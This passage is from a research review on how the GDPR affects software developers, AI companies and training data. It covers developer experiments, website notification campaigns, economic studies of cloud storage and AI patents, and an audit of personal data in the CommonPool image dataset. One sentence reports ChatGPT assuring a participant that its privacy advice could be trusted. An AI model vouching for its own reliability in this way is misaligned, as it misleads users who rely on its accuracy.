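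This result may overstate the effect of the advice, because the developers who asked for it may have been the ones already thinking about privacy. One asked whether they also had to clean the backups and later called the answer "kind of obvious". Another simply told the expert that they had cleaned the backups. In most of their questions, developers asked the expert to approve a solution they had already thought of.

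Among those who didn't message the expert, one was afraid of asking too much, and another said they had perhaps been too lazy and wanted to get the tasks done. Three said they had needed no help, though only one of them had produced a compliant solution. The developer who used the chat most apologised for "bugging" the expert, which gave the paper its title. Across all groups, six developers said they would consult an expert or a legal team in their real jobs. Two of these six had just had an expert available and hadn't written to them, so what developers say in interviews about seeking advice may not match what they do.

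Only four of the 30 developers searched for privacy information, although 12 had no confidence at all that their solutions complied.

Existing code in the app seems to have helped more. The search task had the most compliant solutions (six), and five of them reused a permission system that the researchers had built into the app. The app had no consent system to reuse for the advertising emails. One developer noticed this and sent the emails to everyone anyway, reasoning "okay, you want it, and then you get it". Ten developers considered flaws in the existing code somebody else's responsibility. A company might therefore gain more from building deletion and consent into shared code, as data protection by design suggests, than from reminding each developer of the law.

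### What the laboratory leaves out

The 79 failures out of 90 can't be used to estimate the failure rate at AI companies, because the participants included students and an apprentice, and they had a few hours to understand an unfamiliar program. No colleague reviewed their code before it counted as finished, whereas some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had to pass privacy reviews. Employers can also weaken compliance. *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?*, a 2026 study by Saha, Stäcker and colleagues based on 15 interviews, identifies symbolic compliance within organisations as one reason why software departs from its privacy policy.

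In the laboratory, most developers missed a second copy even though they had repaired the function that made it. AI teams are more likely to make the same kind of mistake than to make it at the same rate. A team that receives a request to delete a forum post may have to find it in the original crawl, the filtered dataset, the files prepared for training and the backups of each. A large AI company may employ specialists to track such copies, and the experiment didn't test people like them.

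### Looking up the rules

In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how well developers can find answers to privacy questions without asking an expert. They recruited 30 software professionals from 17 countries through Upwork and had them read a description of a fitness app. The app collected health data, shared location data, showed personalised advertisements and set no limit on how long it kept data. The researchers and a data protection lawyer had identified ten privacy issues in the description.

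Each participant spent ten minutes listing problems and remedies from memory while thinking aloud. They then spent ten minutes with the web and ten with ChatGPT, in random order. The researchers counted how many new points each source added to the participant's list:

| Source | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 5.23 | 5 |
| Web | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.87 | 4.5 |

ChatGPT's average is misleading because some participants pasted whole answers into their lists, and one list grew by 74 points. The median gain from ten minutes with ChatGPT was about as large as what participants already knew. Even participants who searched the web before using ChatGPT gained only 2.4 points from it on average. Participants mostly found blog posts and other companies' privacy policies, and struggled to tell whether what they read applied to the fitness app.

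A longer list could still miss important problems. ChatGPT mentioned cross-border data transfers in 22 replies, but only nine participants wrote them down. Only two participants noted the sharing of location data, which ChatGPT mentioned in just six replies. ChatGPT mostly gave general advice on good practice and rarely identified problems specific to the app unless a participant pointed to them. One participant asked whether its privacy suggestions could be trusted, and it said they could.

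Twenty-two of the 30 participants rated ChatGPT very or extremely useful, against 20 for the web and ten for their own knowledge. The laboratory experiment helps explain its appeal, since a developer who is embarrassed to bother an expert can ask a chatbot as many questions as they like. The participants used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and newer models would probably spot more of the problems. But nobody in this study wrote any code. In the laboratory experiment, some developers knew about the backups and left them alone, which suggests that a better list doesn't always lead to better software.

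The 10 participants living in the EU or the UK listed 18.7 problems and remedies on average, and the 20 living elsewhere listed 15.9. Individual totals ranged from 3 to 78, so a gap of this size is weak evidence about the effect of living under the GDPR.

### Letters to website owners

Field experiments can reach far more people than laboratory experiments, and participants need not know they are being observed. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking service, without shortening visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Owners could turn on a setting that made Google cut off the end of each address before storing it, and a German court had ruled that leaving it off infringed data protection principles. In July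 2019, thousands of German website owners received a letter or email about the setting. The researchers could detect the setting from outside, so they measured directly whether owners changed it.

The study randomly assigned 4,594 website owners to a control group or to one of 18 versions of the message, which combined two media, three senders and three wordings. The first wording described the harm to visitors' privacy without mentioning the law. The second said that the site was violating the GDPR. The third added that fines could reach 4% of annual turnover, though none of the senders could impose one. After a month, owners who had not fixed the problem got a reminder.

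| | Fixed before the reminder | Fixed after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Control group (no message) | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| All notified owners | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| **Sender** | | |
| Private citizen | 40.1% | 56.1% |
| University computer science group | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| University law group | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| **Wording** | | |
| Harm to privacy | 30.4% | 45.3% |
| GDPR violation | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| GDPR violation and possible fines | 49.9% | 66.3% |
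| **Medium** | | |
| Email | 33.7% | 49.1% |
| Letter | 44.4% | 60.3% |

The first column is better for comparing the wordings, because the researchers mistakenly put the text about fines into every reminder letter from the law group. It also gives a rough estimate of how much each part of the message contributed. A message about privacy alone raised the share of fixed sites by 23.4 percentage points over the control group. Naming the GDPR added 13.0 points, and mentioning fines added another 6.5. The sender mattered less, and only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant. Maass and colleagues suggest that site owners may consider whether a sender could plausibly cause them legal trouble.

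More than half of the effect therefore came from simply telling owners about the problem. In a follow-up survey, only 12.7% of respondents said they had known that the setting was off, and 19.5% had not known that their site used Google Analytics. For these owners, ignorance explains the breach better than resistance to the law does. Of the notified owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics, which was more than they had been asked to do. Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the compliant sites had become non-compliant again.

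The researchers deliberately chose a problem that was easy to fix and that owners had no reason to leave unfixed. They acknowledge that shortening IP addresses does little for privacy in practice. AI developers asked to discard part of their training data would have more to lose, so they would probably comply less often than these owners did.

A similar experiment on security suggests that people also respond to letters that aren't about privacy law. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, a 2021 randomised trial, researchers told German website operators that their sites were leaking information. Within a month, 48.9% of the notified operators had fixed the leak, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Letters again worked better than emails, by up to 25 percentage points. Describing the danger in more detail did not help, and in some letters it made operators less likely to act.

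### Mass emails and legal threats

Finding postal addresses by hand is slow, so a regulator with few staff might prefer automated emails. Utz, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, tested such emails in November 2021 on more than 115,000 websites with privacy problems, such as a missing privacy policy or advertising cookies without a consent notice. The researchers sent nothing to a control group, emailed a second group about the problem, and emailed a third about the problem and possible fines.

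The emails had little effect. Among sites that had lacked a consent notice, 3.85% of those warned about fines no longer had the problem after a week, compared with 2.44% of the control group. This difference of 1.4 percentage points was the largest for any of the privacy problems. For missing privacy policies, the difference was about half a point. Among sites that received an email, the researchers found no added effect from warning about fines.

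Only 55.5% of the notified sites had at least one email reach the recipient's mail server. If the notifications had no effect on the other sites, the 1.4-point effect becomes about 2.5 points (1.4 ÷ 0.555) among the sites an email could reach, which is still far below the effect of the German letters. The researchers notified 127,172 sites, including some with only a security problem, but people opened only 5,731 of the online reports linked in the emails, so few recipients may have read the message.

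The privacy problems were also harder to fix than by changing a single setting. A site owner might have to work out which company's cookie had caused the warning, or find someone to write a privacy policy. Some owners didn't think the law applied to them. In a follow-up survey, 64.9% of respondents with a privacy problem planned to change their site, compared with 90.7% of those with a security problem, an exposed code repository.

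Companies may take a compliance notice more seriously when it carries a credible threat. Utz and colleagues describe a 2021 campaign in which noyb, an Austrian privacy group, contacted more than 500 companies about their cookie notices as a step towards filing complaints with regulators. The companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, although 82% of companies still had at least one problem. The campaign had no randomised control group, so companies might have made some of these fixes anyway.

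Merane and Stremitzer (2025), in *Automated Private Enforcement*, studied a wave of automated private claims in Austria over Google Fonts, a service that supplies typefaces to websites. Sites that load the fonts from Google's servers also send Google their visitors' IP addresses. Using a difference-in-differences comparison of about 1.5 million sites in 32 European countries, they estimate that non-compliance in Austria fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half, within three months. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the claims, Austrian sites would have followed the same trend as sites elsewhere, but it is good evidence that website owners change their code when a claim looks likely.

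Warnings from regulators may also prompt changes, though the evidence is weaker. Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services, reports in *Dutch DPA’s Cookie Crackdown* (2025) that the Dutch authority warned more than 200 websites about misleading cookie banners and that three quarters of them made changes. This does not establish that the new banners were lawful.

All of these campaigns depended on violations that anyone could detect by visiting a website. The same approach could work for an AI company's privacy notice or opt-out form, but not for training data that outsiders can't see.

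### Code written by AI assistants

Developers now routinely leave much of their coding to AI assistants, and most available tests of the resulting code concern security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, found that unless the engineers asked for security constraints, the assistants produced code that looked functional but had incomplete security. The engineers' experience did not reliably predict how well they did. The study also cites an earlier finding that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

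These results cannot replace a privacy test. A perfectly secure version of the health app's search function could still show every doctor every patient's records. Horstmann and colleagues (2026) call the effect of AI-assisted code on privacy compliance a significant research gap.

Some benchmarks test related abilities. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) asks language models to judge whether described cases comply with privacy laws. Giving the models retrieved reference material noticeably lowered their accuracy on GDPR cases, so connecting an assistant to a legal library may not be enough. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and judging a case is different from writing a deletion function. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) tests automated tools that look for GDPR violations in Android apps. Such tools could in principle check code written by either a person or an assistant. *Can You Trust Your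 Copilot?* (2025) rates how coding assistants handle the data of the developers who use them. Those ratings matter when a developer pastes a real patient's record into an assistant, but they don't cover the code the assistant writes.

Testing a coding assistant directly would be fairly easy. The source code and task descriptions from the health app experiment were published, so others could give an assistant the same three tasks, with and without an instruction to comply, and grade the results by the same rules. An assistant might do better than the developers, since shortage of time and fear of bothering an expert would matter less, and it could search the whole program for other copies of a user's data. But it might also repeat the developers' most common shortcut and build on whatever the app already contains, including a mailing function with no consent check.

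## Economic studies of data use and AI patents before and after the GDPR

Economists estimate what European companies would have done without the GDPR by comparing them with similar companies outside Europe that the law doesn't cover. For example, a software firm in Lyon with French customers has had to comply since May 2018, while a similar firm in Ohio with American customers has not.

Economists' studies cover far more companies than any set of interviews, and most don't depend on what developers say about themselves. But the economists observe very little about each company. They count gigabytes or patents, and a gigabyte may contain no personal data.

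### Cloud storage at 37,000 companies

Cloud providers rent storage and processing power to many companies over the internet, and meter the use of both for billing. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024; estimates revised February 2026) analyses these records from one of the largest providers for 2015 to 2021. One of its four authors works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services. The study measures storage in gigabytes and computation in core-hours, so a job that keeps eight processor cores busy for five hours counts as 40 core-hours.

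The records don't include the locations of a company's customers, so the economists sorted companies by the data centres they had used before the GDPR. They treated companies that used only European centres as covered by the law and compared them with companies that used only American ones. This is a reasonable guide, since companies usually rent servers near the people they serve, and the groupings matched headquarters locations for 98% of firms. The economists left out companies that used centres in both regions, because the GDPR covered only some of their data and they could move the rest. That left 37,304 companies from every major industry, about half of them European.

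The economists applied difference-in-differences to the logarithms of storage and computation. Using logarithms measures changes as proportions, so a 10% change at a small shop counts as much as a 10% change at a car maker. Each company serves as its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as one always having stored more video than another. The economists also allowed time trends to differ between 110 groups, one for each combination of 11 industries and ten levels of earlier cloud use. A Spanish retailer that had used the cloud heavily is therefore compared with American retailers that had also used it heavily.

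| EU firms relative to US firms | First year after the GDPR | Second year (to March 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computation | −7.8% | −15.4% |
| Data per unit of computation | −7.2% | −13.1% |

The uncertainty from sampling is fairly small. For storage in the second year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −21% to −30%.

The last row needs a word of explanation, because it bears on whether companies became leaner or simply did less. If a company stores 25.7% less and computes 15.4% less, its data per unit of computation falls to:

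0.743 ÷ 0.846 ≈ 0.88

That is a fall of about 12%. Estimating the ratio directly, on companies that used both services, gives the 13.1% in the table. The published percentages are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls. Converted exactly, they become 22.7% less storage and 14.3% less computation, which implies a fall of about 10% in the ratio. All three estimates show that European firms came to store roughly a tenth less data per unit of computation.

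European companies could have ended up storing 25.7% less data than American ones without reducing the amount they stored. If an American and a European firm both started with 100 terabytes and the American firm's storage doubled to 200, a European firm 25.7% below that would have about 149, or roughly half again as much as it started with. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) point out in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the economic research, that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022. Slower growth would also explain why the German privacy experts interviewed six years after the GDPR took effect had noticed no fall in the data companies collected.

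### Rival explanations for the gap

The calculation gives the law's effect only if European and American storage would have grown at the same rate without the GDPR, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. This can't be observed directly, but the two groups followed similar trends in both storage and computation before the law took effect. The gap opened only afterward and widened gradually, as one would expect if companies needed time to change their systems.

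Demirer and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Switching providers:** The results were similar for companies that used only this provider.
- **Moving data to their own machines:** Start-ups, which seldom own servers, showed similar results, and European firms were less likely than American ones to leave the cloud after the GDPR.
- **Prices:** What companies paid for storage did not diverge between the two regions.
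- **Cookie banners:** Companies that ran websites in the cloud cut back more, but the others cut back too.

These checks address changes in the cloud market better than changes in the wider economy. Martin and von Grafenstein reject the study as evidence that the GDPR caused a slowdown, and their main alternative explanation is AI. American investment in AI accelerated from 2018 and had more than doubled by 2020, while European investment stagnated. If AI projects increased American firms' cloud use, a gap would have opened in the same months even without the GDPR. Their criticism carries some weight because they conclude from other evidence that the GDPR harms European innovation, so the cloud study would have supported their case.

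A coincidence of this kind has misled researchers before. A widely cited study attributed the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store around 2018 to the GDPR, but Martin and von Grafenstein note that Google was removing low-quality apps at the time and that Apple's store had no comparable loss of apps.

Still, an American AI boom does not explain the cloud records well. AI projects use a great deal of computation, so a boom should have opened a wider gap in computation than in storage, but the storage gap was wider. The difference should also have been largest among software firms, but European software firms' storage fell 25.3% behind that of their American counterparts, compared with 40.4% for manufacturers and 18.0% for service companies.

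The finding that the GDPR affected manufacturers most is hard to explain. Martin and von Grafenstein find it implausible, since the personal data a manufacturer holds is mostly about its staff and customers and is fairly easy to justify keeping. Demirer and colleagues suggest that data matters less to manufacturers' products, so they can more easily do without it, or that manufacturers had less sophisticated systems and complied by using less data. Both explanations are possible, but neither is based on observing what manufacturers did.

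A law that works through fear of penalties should have larger effects where regulators are stricter. In countries with above-median strictness, storage fell by a further 6.3 percentage points in the second year, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The strictness index is also weak because it comes from a 2008 survey of firms' opinions about how strict their regulators were.

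The GDPR probably slowed the growth of data storage at ordinary European companies. The timing and the checks on prices and providers favour that reading, and the AI boom doesn't explain the pattern across industries. How much of the 25.7% the law caused is much less certain.

### The estimated cost of data

Demirer and colleagues also asked how much more expensive data would have to become to make companies behave this way. They could not read the answer from invoices, so they built a model of how companies combine data and computation. It treats the GDPR as a surcharge on data, written λ, on top of the price that the cloud provider charges:

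computation ÷ data = constant × [(1 + λ) × price of data ÷ price of computation]^σ

The constant stands for everything else that affects the ratio, such as how productively a company computes. The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. The economists estimated σ from changes in cloud prices, and their estimates for the period before the GDPR were 0.44 in software, 0.41 in services and 0.32 in manufacturing. These low values mean that data and computation are complements, so a company that finds data expensive can't easily make up for it with more computation.

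With an elasticity this low, even a modest change in the ratio implies a large surcharge. For software firms, the economists put λ at 28.1%. Using the earlier elasticity as an illustration:

1.281^0.44 ≈ 1.115

A 28.1% rise in the cost of data leads a software firm to use only about 11.5% more computation per gigabyte. Across all firms, the cost of data rose by an average of 22.4%. The increase was larger for the smallest fifth of companies (28.6%) than for the largest (about 14%), which fits the common view that big companies can spread the work of compliance more easily.

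The 22.4% surcharge represents everything that made data less attractive to keep, including better security, the handling of deletion requests and the expected cost of a fine, rather than an increase in any company's actual bill. It also reflects companies' beliefs about these things, so a manager who greatly overestimates the risk of a fine will cut back as if data really were that expensive.

Martin and von Grafenstein have two objections to this part of the study. The first is that the GDPR regulates all processing of personal data, including computation, so they see no reason why it should raise the cost of storage in particular. Demirer and colleagues answer that if computation also became more expensive, their method measures only the difference and so understates the surcharge. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies mostly give up on data because they think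 the law forbids a use or can't tell whether it does, according to the surveys and case studies that Martin and von Grafenstein cite. When a privacy reviewer blocks a dataset, the developer isn't responding to a higher price. The 22.4% is therefore better understood as a way of expressing the change in behaviour than as a measured cost.

Total costs rose by much less, because storage makes up about 23% of the combined cost of storing and processing data, and that combined cost is a small share of a company's spending.

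| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the combined cost of data and computation | 5.32% | 3.28% | 2.47% |
| Data and computation as a share of spending | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total variable costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

For software, multiplying the second row by the third gives 5.32% × 0.118 ≈ 0.63%, close to the published 0.62%. The economists took the spending shares from industry surveys and call this last step a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

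The total covers only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data. The model leaves out costs that are mostly fixed, such as a data protection officer's salary and the expense of setting up a system for managing personal data. Much of what companies spend on changing procedures and documentation is therefore missing, so a rise of under 1% isn't the full cost of complying with the GDPR.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

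The cloud study excludes firms that operate on both sides of the Atlantic, so the companies that matter most for AI, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and their main competitors, would not be in the sample. Demirer and colleagues suspect that multinationals reacted less than average, because the surcharge was smaller for large firms, but they could not test this. Unlike domestic firms, multinationals can also keep or process their data somewhere else.

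The main sample ends in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. When the economists added three more quarters, the gap seemed to level off, but they place little weight on this because the pandemic and California's new privacy law came at the same time. Large text collections have since become far more valuable, so a surcharge that led a furniture maker to drop old customer records in 2019 might not deter a company in 2026 from keeping text that could improve its next model.

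Finally, the provider's records show the volume of the files but not their contents. A list of a million names and telephone numbers takes up about 40 megabytes, less than many short videos. A company could delete every such list without visibly changing its storage bill, or halve its storage by deleting product photographs without changing its customers' privacy.

### Patents for AI that needs less data

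Patents are closer to the work of AI developers, because an application describes a method that somebody has devised. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, studied AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They classified AI methods by how much data each needs. The data-intensive side is deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples and now underlies chatbots. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the data-saving side includes:

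- rules-based systems, in which people write the rules themselves;
- Bayesian methods, which start from explicit assumptions and update them as evidence comes in;
- transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another;
- synthetic data.

The study then compares applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after the GDPR. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, an earlier study of company profits, Frey and Presidente measured exposure by the share of an industry's output that goes to European consumers. Market exposure suits the GDPR better than a company's address, since the law's reach depends on whose data a company uses. An industry average is still crude, because it treats two firms in the same industry alike even if only one has European customers.

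Applicants with more exposure moved towards data-saving methods. The blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the paper's estimate of the shift as about 1% in each direction. After 2018, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points among EU-based applicants, and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5 points. Martin and von Grafenstein call the effect small and say it barely reduced the American lead in data-saving patents. They also report that total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1%.

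The direction of the shift is more interesting than its size, because AI inventors in general were moving the other way during the 2010s, towards methods that needed more data. *Redirecting AI*, a 2025 VoxEU column on the same research, attributes the shift mainly to EU-based firms. One possible reason is that these firms depend on European customers and European data for most of their business, whereas an American company can develop a data-intensive method at home and consider European rules when it launches a product.

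If the estimate is right, the GDPR influenced which technical problems researchers chose to work on, as well as documents and reviews. That effect would be unusual because it happens before anyone has collected a dataset. But a method that needs less data doesn't necessarily use less personal data. A deep learning system that predicts the weather may need huge amounts of data but none about people, while a short list of rules for approving loans may require intimate details of an applicant's finances.

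Classifying transfer learning as data-saving is also a problem, because the technique can reduce the data a company needs without reducing the total collected. A company that adapts an existing language model needs only a small dataset of its own because the original developer has already trained the model on a vast one. Most businesses that build on large language models today do something like this, so a classification that was sensible for 2010 to 2021 would now count much of the chatbot industry's work as data-saving. Synthetic data have a similar weakness because, as developers told Klymenko and colleagues, they come from real records.

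Patents also record what companies invent, which is only weak evidence of what they use. A company may patent a data-saving method and never adopt it, or adopt one that somebody else published. Patent counts can't show, for example, whether a developer trained a released model with differential privacy.

### Did Europe patent less AI?

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) looked at the number of AI patents instead of their type. In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, they compared patent counts in countries that the GDPR affected with counts in countries it did not. The data covered more than 550,000 patents, according to Northeastern University, where Dau works. After the EU announced the GDPR, the affected countries produced AI patents at a lower rate than the others.

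Because of its starting date, this study measures the effect of expectations. Yoon and colleagues argue that inventors expected personal data to become harder to access and reconsidered their projects before the law could bind them. The cloud records show little sign that companies acted early, but the two findings are compatible because a company can wait until the deadline to clean up its stored data, while a research team choosing a project has to guess what the rules will be in several years.

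They also found a weaker effect in countries that score high on individualism and a stronger one in countries whose cultures tend to avoid uncertainty. This agrees with Martin and von Grafenstein's review, in which von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, blames much of the GDPR's trouble in Germany on a highly risk-averse compliance culture. The same legal text may stop a project in one country and only delay it in another. But scores for national culture are crude, and countries that differ in culture also differ in their industries, universities and regulators.

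Comparisons between whole countries are especially sensitive to events outside Europe. China's AI patenting surged in these years for reasons that had little to do with European privacy law, and universities and government institutions contributed heavily. A comparison group that includes China would make Europe appear to fall behind even if the GDPR had no effect. Researchers also disagree about which patents count as AI, and one definition can produce a total several times larger than another.

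In the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. They found no absolute decline in European innovation after any of the three, and in AI the EU did better than the United States.

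The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tomić and Dragičević compared AI patents before and after the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, but for the GDPR they counted patents in privacy technology. Their AI result therefore can't refute a claim about the GDPR's effect on AI patents several years earlier. They also give weight to the lack of an absolute decline, whereas Yoon and colleagues applied a different test. European cloud storage didn't decline either, but it still ended up well below the level that the American comparison implied. Rydfors studied the same question as Yoon and colleagues in *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a bachelor's thesis covering Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. The thesis found no significant effect, but with three countries it could easily have missed a small one.

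The result for privacy technology has more to do with developers' practice. After the GDPR, the EU produced fewer privacy-technology patents relative to its comparators but more high-quality ones. Tomić and Dragičević suggest that regulation can push out low-value filings while sustaining valuable ones. Frey and Presidente's earlier paper, as Martin and von Grafenstein summarise it, found that the GDPR increased research and patenting in compliance-related technology. Martin and von Grafenstein also trace a new industry of privacy-compliance software directly to the GDPR and report that American firms dominate it. If American companies responded to the GDPR by patenting privacy tools, both findings could hold, because the law would have increased patenting while Europe looked weaker in a comparison with America.

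As with cloud storage, the GDPR can also affect the comparison group. The problem is worse for patents because an American software company that hopes to sell privacy tools in Europe has much more reason to react to the GDPR than a shop in Ohio does.

Martin and von Grafenstein judge that the GDPR significantly harms European innovation, but Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the EU-US gap in research intensity to strict regulation.

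### Better practice or less activity

A company that stores less data may have deleted records it didn't need, as data minimisation requires, or it may have cancelled a project or never started one. All of these reduce the amount of personal data at risk, but only deleting unneeded records improves how the company handles the data it works with.

The cloud records offer a rough way to tell these apart. If European companies had only deleted files they never used, their computation should have stayed about the same. Demirer and colleagues make this point and conclude that companies did more than remove unused data. In logarithms, the second-year gap was 0.257 for storage and 0.154 for computation. About three fifths of the storage gap is therefore what one would expect if companies had simply scaled back their computing, and the other two fifths reflects less data stored per unit of computation.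 The split is only descriptive, since some companies may have computed less because they had already given up the data.

Software firms reduced their data per unit of computation more than most, by 19.6% in the second year, while the fall at manufacturers was a statistically insignificant 4.3%. The manufacturers' large cuts look more like a drop in activity, and the software firms' smaller cuts include more change in how they worked. Software firms are the group in the sample most similar to AI developers, though most of them probably did no AI work.

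Von Grafenstein would object to using storage as a measure of minimisation. He reads minimisation as requiring a company to weaken the link between the data and identifiable people as far as its purpose allows, not to process as little data as possible. A developer who replaces the names in a medical dataset with codes weakens that link but saves no space, and may need extra space for the key, so the cloud study would not detect the improvement.

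The review gives a small example of a privacy restriction that lowered data quality. Economists at a major European public institution had to limit their scraping of prices from the web in case they accidentally collected personal data from product reviews. A filter that removed the reviews and kept the prices might have protected the reviewers just as well, but building one takes more effort than restricting scraping.

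Surveys of German companies point to the same kind of loss. In the trade association Bitkom's annual survey, 52% of respondents in 2024 said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% in 2022 and 2023. About half of those respondents said that it complicated training models with enough data. ZEW, a research institute that does not represent companies, found that 24% of information-economy firms thought the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. Companies have an interest in complaining about regulation, and more of them were trying to use AI by 2024, but they reported effects on projects and training data as well as on paperwork.

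Other ZEW data suggest that some companies changed their products. In 2019 and 2020, sales from incremental innovations rose slightly among firms affected by the GDPR, while sales from radical innovations fell. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the incremental innovations were existing products that companies had altered to comply. If so, a few of them were examples of data protection by design.

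Better data practices and more AI activity can also go together. Cao and Kretschmer (2026), in *Regulation as opportunity*, found that large American financial companies with higher market shares in Europe increased their revenues more after the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein report that the same companies invested more in machine learning. The proposed explanation is that the GDPR forced them to find out what data they held, put it into standard formats and control who used it, and that AI projects need the same groundwork. The idea is appealing, especially since one practitioner interviewed by Lee and colleagues doubted that anyone at their organisation knew every model in use. But the sample consists of 11 companies, all rich and based in the United States, and a bank with a large European business may differ from its competitors in many other ways.

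Some reductions in data collection were temporary. According to research that Martin and von Grafenstein summarise, European websites' use of tracking technology fell by about 15% immediately after May 2018 but had largely recovered by the end of the year. On European news and media sites, European visitors received an average of about 87 third-party cookies before the drop, 32 after it, and 58 after a partial recovery. Companies had learned to design consent banners that nudged people to agree, and regulators mostly tolerated them. The cloud gap, in contrast, kept widening for two years. A study that stopped in the summer of 2018 would therefore have overestimated the law's effect on tracking and underestimated its effect on storage.

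Privacy law can also change where a company gets its data without reducing the total amount. Research on voice-controlled AI products found that California's privacy law restricted trade in data and so favoured companies that already had large stores of their own data. After the law passed, those companies invested more and their customers became more satisfied. Martin and von Grafenstein report that when the GDPR required companies to ask their customers for consent again, firms with established customer relationships could get permission to collect more data than before, as long as customers saw some benefit in it.

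## Audits of training datasets and released models

Auditors can search a training dataset for personal data if its makers have published it, and they can test whether a released model repeats text about real people. These audits provide the most direct evidence available on technical change because they examine the data or the model itself. But most audits take only a single measurement, so they can show that personal data remains in a dataset but not how much more there would have been without privacy law.

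### Personal data in a public image dataset

DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers released in April 2023 for training image models. The release contains captions and links to the images, plus a program that downloads the images from the original websites. The researchers took the links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, using snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They intended the collection for academic research, but the licence also allows commercial use. By 2025, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

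In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The auditors used software to read text in the images, then searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data. Presidio raised many false alarms, such as flagging random digits as account numbers, so they counted only items they had checked by eye.

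Even this small subset contained credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. The auditors also found 142 samples that linked a full name to the person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

To estimate the number of résumés in the collection, the auditors ran a keyword search on a sample of one thousandth of it and found 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of them, the auditors found an online profile or news story about the same person that matched the résumé on at least three details. This suggests that the whole collection contains about 168,000 such résumés, with a confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number of résumés is probably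 higher, because the keywords were English and the count left out résumés of people without a public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

### What the makers had cleaned

CommonPool's makers warned in their documentation that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They ran a face detector called SCRFD over the images and set the download program to blur every detected face by default. Models trained on the blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals. However, users can turn the blurring off, and the published coordinates of each face make the faces easier to extract.

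To check the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. In 1,445 images, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The auditors looked at all of these and confirmed that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up to the whole collection:

854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

The confidence interval for the number of images with unblurred faces is 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces were very small and would be hard to recognise, though some were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. SCRFD caught most faces, finding them in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 samples, but the collection is so large that the faces it missed still appear in about a hundred million images.

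Even a perfect face detector would have missed most of the other problems. The makers had not searched the captions or the text inside images for names, email addresses or identity numbers, so someone whose face was blurred could still be identified by a name in the caption. Hundreds of thousands of images in the sample also contained metadata from the camera, which in some cases included the photographer's full name or the exact place where the picture was taken.

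Copying between websites makes cleaning datasets even harder. The auditors traced one social security number to a military document that someone had apparently posted on their own social media account. CommonPool had collected it from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it out of the dataset. People could use an opt-out tool to remove their data, but only if they knew it was there.

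Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, conclude that the GDPR covers the collection and that the blurring was at best an incomplete attempt at data protection by design. They doubt that a developer could justify using all the data under legitimate interests, since a general image model has little need for 136,000 résumés. They also argue that the exemptions for publicly available information in California's and Oregon's privacy laws do not cover indiscriminate scraping, because both laws require a reasonable basis for believing that people made their data public, and a developer lacks that basis if it copies everything automatically.

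This is a strict reading by authors who want stronger rules, and no court has ruled on it. They accept that US state laws may not apply to the academics who compiled the dataset, which would leave most of the legal duties with companies that train on it. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping are more lenient towards developers who filter beforehand and delete sensitive data they find later.

### How filters work and where they fail

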